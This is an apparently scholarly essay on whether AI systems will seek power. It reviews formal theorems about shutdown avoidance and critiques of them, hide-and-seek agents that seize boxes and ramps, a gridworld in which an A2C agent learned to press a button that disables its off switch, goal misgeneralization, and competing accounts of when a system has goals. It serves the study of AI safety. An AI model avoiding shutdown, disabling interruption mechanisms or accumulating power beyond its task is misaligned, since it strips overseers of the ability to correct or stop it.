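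In a trained system, exploration can meet this need. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. In their example, the reward depends on the items a player holds at the end of an attempt. DQN, a model-free learner from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. Changing the items' values cannot make it leave, because rewards it never encounters cannot affect what it learns. If a key were worth more than a sword, an algorithm that explored three more rooms could learn to take the key from the first room and stay there. If we swapped the two values, it would learn to leave and fetch the sword.

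A model-free learner can show the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem describes if it encountered the relevant options in training. The trained policy doesn't need to represent those options, because the training process has already tried them. In their terms, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The theorem compares the policies that different rewards would produce. It doesn't show that any one of those policies would recognize a new source of power in an unfamiliar environment.

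Turner and Tadepalli extend the idea to highly capable agents in the real world with what they label speculation. They suggest that such an agent may be optimising goals represented inside it, over its own model of the environment, and that different rewards in training would give it different goals. The theorem doesn't require planning, but their most worrying application of it assumes something close to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning.

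### Trained agents in new situations

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that training has left with some goal consistent with the rewards it received. The agent then faces a new situation in which it must choose between shutting down and carrying on. Because the training rewards never covered this situation, many different goals fit them equally well, and Krakovna and Kramar ask how many of those goals favour shutdown.

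Their proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent can collect only once, with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. In a made-up example with a discount factor of 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of 1 and a charging station gives 0.05 per step. Staying at the station forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, the station is worth 10 and shutdown only 0.05, so the agent avoids shutdown. Under a second goal, the station gives 1 per step and shutdown gives 0.5, so the agent stays at the station. It still does so after the swap, when the station is worth 5 and shutdown 1. Each goal that favours shutdown thus has a partner that avoids it, while some goals avoid shutdown both before and after the swap. Neither swap changes any reward that the agent received in training. The argument needs a high discount factor so that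 repeated rewards can outweigh a single one.

This result covers new situations, but it requires two strong assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, rather than habits that happened to earn reward, and it must still pursue that goal competently in the new situation. An agent that didn't recognise the off switch, or didn't understand that shutting down would end its visits to the charging station, would not behave as predicted. Carlsmith states the same requirements explicitly, as planning and recognition.

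Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote to their 2022 paper that they use "reward function" loosely for the goals of a trained agent. They cite an essay from the same year in which Turner argues that capable reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce systems best understood as optimising their reward. A theorem about most reward functions therefore applies to a trained system only so far as the system has goals that function like rewards, and the theorem does not establish whether a particular system has such goals.

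### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad raises three objections to the 2019 theorems. The first is that they do not address the question that matters for human disempowerment. They show that many agents would avoid shutdown and keep their options open, but an agent might do this to save whales or to help people. Power in this sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Turner and colleagues conjecture, as an extrapolation, that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

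Thorstad's next objection is that the counting argument can also favour a harmless outcome. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. He has sympathy for the second answer, but thinks it undermines the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

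Suppose that the robot's off state comes in five versions, each with an indicator light of a different colour. If we draw a separate value for every state, the off states outnumber the others by five to three, and the robot switches itself off with probability 5/8. If the robot doesn't care about colours, the five off states share one value, and the probability of staying on returns to 3/4. These probabilities depend on which differences between states matter to the agent, which we cannot derive from the theorem. Part of the shutdown argument survives, since more of what agents care about plausibly happens while they are running than while they are off. But that is a claim about the goals agents are likely to have, and it needs separate evidence.

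Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, so rearranging them shows little about what that agent will do. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values helping at 1 and the crimes at −100, −150 and −500. In three quarters of the rearrangements, some crime comes out best, as in the robot example. It doesn't follow that he could easily have been a criminal, or that listing more crimes would raise the chance, because neither upbringing nor training produces values at random.

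Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only when we lack prior information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. Krakovna and Kramar's result is a more direct reply. They count only the goals that fit the training rewards and find that shutdown avoidance is still common among them. But they assume that the values in the new situation can be rearranged, and an agent that had learned a general rule about obeying its operators might carry that rule over. The theorem doesn't address whether training teaches such rules, which is an empirical question.

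In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is right in the idea of instrumental power-seeking with fewer assumptions. He notes that the earlier theorems generally assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards and also depend on particular kinds of environment. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and allows any utility function over those outcomes. A position in the tree gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

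In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. Survival is roughly such a case, because a surviving agent could usually get the results of its own death by doing nothing. If the larger range of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might with extra money or computing power, then practically every agent with any preferences will choose the larger range. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

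Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither condition holds. Tarsney can compare some of these cases by relabelling outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, but he also proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first option, which lets it do so with certainty. An agent that cares about achieving only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. To say which option gives more useful power, we'd have to know what sort of goals the agent is likely to have.

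He finds the argument more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would attract most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it required a very large sacrifice. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power, he thinks we may be able to predict relatively little from the fact that power is useful. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, but he observes that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent being disposed to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

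Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and calls this a substantive assumption. Such an agent ranks each branch of the tree by the best lottery actually available on that branch. Like the optimal robot, it therefore acts as if it knew its options. The theorems would not hold for an agent whose model included only a small part of the tree.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

We don't need to count goals if we already know the agent's objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find incentives from a graph called a causal influence diagram. The graph has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables, with arrows that show what directly affects what.

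Consider a delivery robot that can guard its off switch. One arrow runs from the decision to guard the switch to whether the robot keeps running, and another runs from there to the number of parcels it delivers, which is its utility:

guard the switch → robot keeps running → parcels delivered

The robot can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. Here such a path runs through "robot keeps running", so the robot may gain by controlling whether it keeps running. The path doesn't determine how strong any such incentive is, or whether it is an incentive to stay on or to be switched off. If continued running led to fewer deliveries, perhaps because the robot blocked a faster one, the path would be the same but the robot would have a reason to let people switch it off.

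The diagram can also include the speed of the robot's processor, with an arrow to parcels delivered but none from the decision. A faster processor would help, but the robot's decision cannot affect its speed. The robot still has an incentive concerning the processor under the 2019 definition, because it would gain if it could set the speed at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, and so overstating the incentives that shape its policy. The control incentive excludes such events, including the chess program on a laptop gaining extra processing power.

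The arrows have to describe the real environment. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and his co-authors compare two diagrams of a situation in which a variable affects utility. Only the diagram with an arrow for that effect reveals the incentive to control the variable. The analysis thus shows what would be worth controlling, given how the world works, for an agent that optimises its objective. It includes no separate node for the agent's beliefs.

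To predict a planner's behaviour, we also need a diagram of the world as the planner models it. Suppose the delivery robot's model has no arrow from the off switch to whether the robot keeps running. The diagram of the real world still contains that path, and guarding the switch would still lead to more deliveries, but the robot has no reason to plan to guard it. A robot that learned by trial and error might still come to guard the switch if doing so had earned it more reward.

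## Power-seeking learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds

Researchers have trained agents that behave roughly as this robot might. In one experiment agents learned to seize objects, and in another an agent learned to disable a mechanism that interrupted it, though neither behaviour was rewarded for its own sake. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and involve small neural networks in simulated worlds, so they are weak evidence of what current AI systems can do. They are still useful because we know exactly what the agents earned reward for and how much practice they had.

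### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents that Carlsmith cites come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Each game takes place in a physics simulation with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

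A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and no agent receives a reward during this phase. After that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive −10 for straying too far outside the play area.

Baker and colleagues used a standard model-free method with two networks. The policy network chose the actions, and a second network, called the critic, estimated how much reward would follow, which helped to train the policy. The agents played against each other, so whenever one team improved, the other faced a harder game. Six strategies appeared in turn:

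1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
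5. After 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box they are gripping moves with them.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Their standard network needed 132 million games and 34 hours of training to reach it. The variety of the games also mattered. When every game had one agent per team, no walls, and the same boxes in the same starting positions, only two stages appeared.

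These agents took about 100 million games to start using ramps, while a planner that understood ramps could have used one in its first game. This suggests that the agents learned their strategies by trial and error rather than by reasoning. Model-free training could still have produced a network that predicts what a seeker would do with an unlocked ramp.

Carlsmith calls the boxes and ramps "resources", and adds that competing agents also have an incentive to control things that would be useful only to their opponents. The hiders have little use for a ramp, but they gain by keeping it away from their shelter. Carlsmith expects the same basic dynamic to apply to more sophisticated systems in the real world, where resources would include money and computing power.

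He also notes that the trainers weren't trying to discourage this behaviour. It seemed to him that the experiment was designed to test whether tool use would emerge, though he had not looked into its history. The design supports his impression, since the agents had objects to grab, an action for locking them, and a preparation phase. So the experiment shows that agents rewarded for one thing can learn to seize another, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen if trainers penalised it.

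### What the agents could do in other tasks

Baker and colleagues then retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents they had first rewarded for exploring.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box somewhere among six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
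| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents trained from scratch, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is surprising, because hiders had practised building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the box-placing tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones. Agents did get better at returning to a starting position, by 20 per cent between the first stage and the last. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents reused some of what they had learned about representing the scene,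 but could not easily reuse their skills.

If the later agents had learned something general, such as that boxes block the way, we might expect it to help them build, so the results are some evidence that they hadn't. The evidence isn't conclusive because the researchers reset the final layer of each network before retraining, and the agents may have had knowledge that the new layer could not easily use.

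The agents had certainly learned more than fixed sequences of moves, because the hiders built shelters even though the layout changed from game to game. They also coped without further training when a game had four to six hiders, or three or four ramps, although their reward gradually fell.

### Learning to avoid interruption

Bostrom lists continued operation among the things that help with most goals, and a simpler experiment tested whether trained agents would protect it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small worlds made at the AI company DeepMind. In one of them, a robot has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. One cell in the corridor represents an off switch. Half the time, a robot that enters this cell has to stay there until the episode ends. The robot can disable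 the switch by stepping on a button, but this makes its route longer.

The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, a property called safe interruptibility, but the reward favours avoiding it. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the robot, while the route past the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted robot keeps losing points until the episode ends at 100 steps, and finishes with −100. The direct route therefore earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, compared with 38 for the route past the button.

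Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, a successor to DQN, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it and walked through the corridor. Both learners were model-free, meaning they had no built-in world model, and both had small networks and the same reward, so the difference has to come from how they learned.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had predicted such a difference. They compared two rules for updating the value of an action. The rule called Q-learning, on which Rainbow is based, is the one that taught the earlier robot to fetch keys. The other is called Sarsa. They move the value towards different targets:

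Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The Sarsa and Q-learning update rules differ when an operator sometimes overrides the agent's choice. Sarsa's target then includes the action the operator forced on the agent, so the agent learns to assign low values to situations where the operator often intervenes. Q-learning's target still uses the best action, as though the agent would be free to take it.

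The proof uses a small case with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can receive a reward of 1 per step on a route where an operator sometimes forces it to take an action worth 0, or 0.9 per step on a route without interference. Without interruptions, the first route would be worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the second 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the first route is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. Q-learning still values it at 2. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa ignore interruptions in the same way: when an operator intervenes, Sarsa should update on an action it would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

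These guarantees concern the long run and require the agent to keep exploring every option. They also require the interruption to count as an override of the agent's action rather than an event in its environment. In the gridworld, when a robot in the off-switch cell tries to go left, the mechanism may make it go up instead, which leaves it where it is. Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow slightly so that it recorded this as the result of going up. The estimated value of going left then stayed high, and the corridor looked as good as it would have without interruptions. Recording the failed move under "left" would have given Rainbow evidence against taking the corridor.

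*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) concludes that an agent's behaviour here is determined by the objective its learning algorithm satisfies in the limit. It also finds a drawback to this kind of indifference. In another gridworld, an agent can drink whisky that makes its later actions unreliable. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone drink the whisky, because they don't account for changes to their own actions. Those that do account for such changes avoid the whisky but disable the switch.

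An agent can learn to avoid interruption without planning, and planning doesn't automatically lead an agent to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent that plans with models of its environment, and learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. They leave open whether the same is possible for every algorithm, and how to handle an interruption that the agent knows about in advance.

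The task is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it among tests for language-model agents. Unlike agents trained from scratch with A2C, these may start with knowledge of what an off switch is.

### Three systems and one button

A simplified version of the task makes it easier to compare learning with foresight. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. An interruption stops half of all attempts on the direct route, so the average reward there is 0.5. A detour past a button reduces the reward by 0.1 but disables the interruption, so the reward is 0.9.

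A simple model-free learner keeps an average score for each route. At first it has no reason to prefer either, so it tries both. Once the averages settle near 0.5 and 0.9, it takes the detour every time. The two averages contain no information that the button disables anything, or even that the button matters more than the walk.

A planner with a complete model calculates the same two values before it sets off and presses the button on its first attempt. If a planner's model includes the interruption but not the effect of the button, the planner predicts that it may not reach the goal, but in its model the detour only adds a cost. It therefore values the detour at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and takes the direct route. This system plans competently and would gain by disabling the interruption, but it doesn't try because its model leaves out what the button does.

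Suppose engineers then replace the button with a lever somewhere else. Pulling it also costs 0.1 and disables the interruption, but none of the systems has ever encountered it. The model-free learner still walks to where the button used to be and is then interrupted half the time, so it scores 0.4 on average. If each trip moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the score it receives, the estimate will take about 16 trips to fall from 0.9 to below 0.5. The learner will then use the direct route, unless it happens to pull the lever while exploring. A planner that can work out what the lever does will pull it on the first attempt. A planner whose model was complete only for the old layout will do no better than the one that didn't know about the button.

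| System | Button, first attempt | Button, after practice | Lever, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | No preference yet | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Planner whose model covers both devices | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Planner whose fixed model covers neither device | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model-free learner in this example counts interruptions against the direct route, as Sarsa would. A Q-learner that treated interruptions as overrides would value the direct route at 1 and never prefer the button.

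Repeated reward can therefore replace foresight, but only in situations the learner has met or treats much like them. Broader practice would extend this range, as with the robot trained in ten thousand buildings, but narrow practice can leave a network almost helpless outside its training conditions. Leike and colleagues also trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a lake of lava by a bridge that was always in the same place, and then moved the bridge by one cell. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, but the agents averaged −78.5 and −72.5, and some ran straight at the lava.

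### Habit or instrumental power-seeking

The definition of instrumental power-seeking doesn't specify whether the agent must foresee that power will help it achieve its objective, or whether it is enough that power did so during training. If training history is enough, then hiders that lock ramps purely out of habit are seeking power instrumentally, and so is the learner that keeps only two averages.

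That reading is too broad to be very useful. Almost any rewarded behaviour that gains something useful would qualify, and we could not infer from the label that an agent would take an unfamiliar opportunity. It seems better to call the behaviour a learned habit unless there is evidence that the agent currently responds to what the resource would do. By that standard, the two-average learner has a habit. The hide-and-seek agents may have more than a habit, but the published results are not enough to tell.

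The hiders lock the ramps during the preparation phase, when they receive no reward, but this does not by itself show foresight. Delayed reward can teach the behavior without any prediction of what the seekers will do, just as the value of opening a door came to raise the value of picking up a key. It would be more informative to make the ramps useless to the seekers and see whether the hiders stopped locking them.

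It is also unclear whether controlling boxes is power in the relevant sense. Hide-and-seek alone has too few objectives to settle this, but Baker and colleagues also tried other games. When hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while out of sight, they learned to build their shelters around the food. In another game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost reward when they did. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, before the seekers could move, and trap them there with boxes. The designers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

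Boxes thus served several objectives in this small world, and in the last game they gave one team control over the other, so it is reasonable to call them power relative to their environment. The agents needn't have known this, though. The hiders took tens of billions of time steps to learn the trap in that game, and nothing suggests they understood that boxes are useful in general. They also had no way to affect people or the world outside the simulation, which is the kind of power that concerns Carlsmith.

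The designers describe pressing the gridworld button as defeating a human control, which makes it look closer to his concern. A2C only encountered a cell in which it sometimes got stuck, and it would have behaved the same way if the cell had represented a patch of mud and the button a plank to put over it. The experiment shows that ordinary reward can teach an agent to remove a safeguard, which is a problem for anyone who trains agents this way, but it gives no reason to expect that A2C would look for another way to stay switched on.

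### Power that becomes valuable for itself

Carlsmith sets aside the possibility that a system comes to value power for its own sake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that may have developed a small-scale version of this. They trained it in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, but none for collecting keys.

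The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with three keys and six chests, every key is worth finding because each one can open another chest. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, three keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

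Langosco and colleagues say the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned to pursue keys more easily because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress, and in training more keys did mean more reward. They compare this to humans, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, though evolution selected for descendants.

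In the training mazes, keys were an instrumental resource. In the test mazes, half of the keys were useless, but the agent pursued them anyway. An agent that valued keys for themselves would do this, but so would one with a simple habit of walking towards any key it could see. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not show that the network had learned its own optimisation process, which it might use to search for ways to get more keys.

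It is also unclear which part of such an agent would do the valuing. In a related experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to run to a coin always placed next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent's critic learned to give high values near the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, away from the spot the critic rated most highly. We could say that this agent valued the wall, based on its critic, or moving right, based on its behaviour.

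The difference between instrumental and intrinsic power-seeking may matter little in practice when spare resources might turn out to be useful. People save money without knowing what they will spend it on, and an agent that faces unpredictable tasks would be sensible to keep a few spare keys. No agent can work out how every step serves its final goal. But this argument doesn't apply to the test mazes, where the spare keys could not be useful.

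This difference changes when we should expect power-seeking. A planner with short-term goals has little reason to seek power, but a system that values power for its own sake might seek it anyway. Such a system could also seek power when doing so is pointless or likely to fail, which might make its power-seeking easier to notice.

Training on the original mazes could not have separated the two motives reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reuses the keys and chests, compares the goal of opening chests with a goal that also rewards keys for their own sake. The two goals favour nearly the same behaviour in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, but not in most mazes with ten keys and three chests, where an agent that values keys will make long detours to collect them. Even a small share of training levels where the goals favour different behaviour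 may change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin instead of the end of the level.

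## When it is right to say that a system has a goal

Langosco and colleagues' coin agent ran to the right-hand end of the level even when the coin was somewhere else. Its goal may have been to reach the wall there or to move right, or it may have had no goal, only a habit of running. A system has an instrumental incentive to seek power only if it has an objective that power would help it achieve, so anyone who predicts that a system will seek power has to say what the system is trying to achieve and give evidence for it.

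Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to decide whether a system has a goal, and they disagree even about very simple systems. Five examples show how the proposals differ: a thermostat, a ball rolling downhill, a forest fire, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, and a neural network that has learned to find its way through mazes. The bacterium swims in short straight runs separated by random turns, and it turns less often while the sugar around it is increasing. This takes it towards the sugar, although it never senses where the sugar is.

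### Judging by results

In a 2018 essay about bottle caps, the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected to the kind of definition on which a system has a goal if its presence makes some outcome much more likely. A cap makes water much more likely to stay in a bottle, so this definition would imply that the cap has the goal of keeping the water in. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything could, but only by accident, and it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

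In a 2020 essay, the researcher Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A house with a thermostat qualifies, because it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. So does the bacterium, which will climb the sugar gradient again if we move it. The bottle cap doesn't qualify, because nothing puts spilled water back.

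But the ball also reaches the bottom of the valley from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if we kick it uphill. The forest fire roughly fits too, since it can start almost anywhere and end with the same burnt forest, and it may relight a patch that firefighters have put out.

This fits Flint's account, which describes a process that needs no mind and no separate agent. The ball, the valley and gravity together make up the optimising system. Kenton and colleagues point out that the account therefore does not specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also proposed checking whether a system is redirectable, meaning that it can be changed to head for a different target. We can redirect the house by turning a dial, but we can also redirect the ball by digging a new valley. As Kenton and colleagues observe, changing almost any part of a system will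 change where it ends up.

We can also infer little from robust convergence about how a system would cope with an unfamiliar obstacle. For example, a ball that rolls into a wall stays behind it, even if there is a gap one metre to the left.

### The intentional stance

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in saying that a system has goals if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this approach the intentional stance. The main alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict the behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

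Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two stances on some of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which physics predicts directly. The same is true of the ball. Wind, slope and dry wood predict a forest fire's path better than the idea that the fire wants more forest. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The bacterium is also a close case. Saying that it wants sugar predicts where it will probably end up, while the rule about turning predicts both this and its wandering path.

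Describing the maze-runner by its goal is much simpler than listing the numbers inside its network. Orseau and colleagues say the same of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves. It plays at a high level even without the program's look-ahead search, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that merely reacts to the current position.

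In their calculation, an observer watches a triangle move around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compares two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one half. The first is that the triangle is a device following a table that lists its next move for each combination of the kind of cell it is facing and its last move. There are 24 such combinations and four moves, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. The second is that the triangle is an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. The observer works out the best moves for each balloon and assumes that an agent usually makes one of them but sometimes errs.

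The observer then calculates how probable the path is under each hypothesis, averaging over all the tables or over all the goals and error rates. Because the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the path if the triangle is an agent, and D is the probability of the path if it is a device. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 940 times D, so the probability that it was an agent was about 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, D was over 200 million times A. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. A was still almost 100,000 times D, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple table was unlikely to lead there.

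This method has an advantage over judging by results because it tests whether a plain mechanical description would work as well. But it is based only on what the system actually does. Kenton and colleagues object that it could wrongly classify a system as an agent when its responses are optimal by accident, like those of their rock.

### Goals inside the system

Others hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the outcome and helps cause its behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe a philosophical view on which agents act because of mental states such as beliefs and desires. For example, you reach for a cup because you want coffee and believe there is some in it. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a demanding standard for AI.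 A system must pursue its objectives through multi-step planning, and must keep and update a representation of its environment that influences its decisions.

The ball and the fire have no such representation. A thermostat stores a temperature setting, which might count as a very simple representation of its target, but it doesn't represent what the heater does. The bacterium keeps a brief record of recent sugar levels, but nothing in that record represents the sugar's source. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) note in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that biologists have explained goal-directed behaviour in bacteria and flatworms without appealing to representations at all. Whether the maze-runner represents the exit depends on what it learned, and we may not be able to tell that from its route.

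This account fits Carlsmith's argument best, because he needs systems that choose actions by considering where they lead. It may be too strict as a general account of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also cite experiments in which mice seemed to track their progress through a task without needing to represent its goal explicitly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require human-like mental states for agency, since a robot could pursue complex goals in a room without human-like beliefs about it.

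### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues also hold that agents act for reasons, but they test for this by looking at behaviour. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a company that sets a price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

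Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

if it chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

if it chooses left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

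If the cheese is usually on the right, and a mouse on the ice usually ends up on the side it chooses, a mouse that wants cheese should choose right. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would behave the same way, so we have to change something to tell them apart. We can move the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, its choice depended on where the cheese was likely to be. We can also leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that wants cheese should then choose left. The researchers' algorithms use the results of such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at, so nobody has to assume this in advance.

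An ordinary thermostat fails the test because, if we replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained reinforcement learning policies in the same way. The policy is usually frozen after training, so it won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

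By the same reasoning, even a bottle cap is part of a system with a goal if we include the factory, because the factory would make wider caps if bottles were wider. That seems right, as long as we don't attribute the goal to the cap itself.

Suppose we made the ramps in hide-and-seek useless to the seekers. If the hiders stopped locking them only after retraining, we would attribute the adaptation to training. If they stopped within a few games, with their weights frozen, the trained network itself would be adapting. Most networks of this kind may not adapt without retraining, but a network with memory could.

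The table compares the accounts so far. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. discuss some of these cases, and the other verdicts follow from applying the definitions.

| System | Converges robustly on a target | Goal is the better description | Represents its goal | Adapts if its actions have new effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with the house | Borderline | Barely | Only with its designers |
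| Ball rolling downhill | Yes, with the valley | No | No | No |
| Forest fire | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Borderline | No | Probably only with its evolution |
| Trained maze-runner | Yes, in familiar mazes | Yes, in familiar mazes | Unknown | Usually only with its training |

### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on this work but find two faults in it. First, the test requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the setting for how slippery the ice is. In a simple mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only when the variables are labelled this way, although the causal model is essentially the same without the labels. Second, the test gives only a yes or no answer, whereas they think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

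Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, follows Dennett in asking how well a goal predicts behaviour. We choose a decision to study and a utility function that the system might be pursuing. We then need a prediction of what a system with that goal would do, and this must allow for different levels of skill. For each level of average success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it, since this assumes nothing about the system apart from its goal and its competence. For a single decision, it has the form:

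P(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the actions

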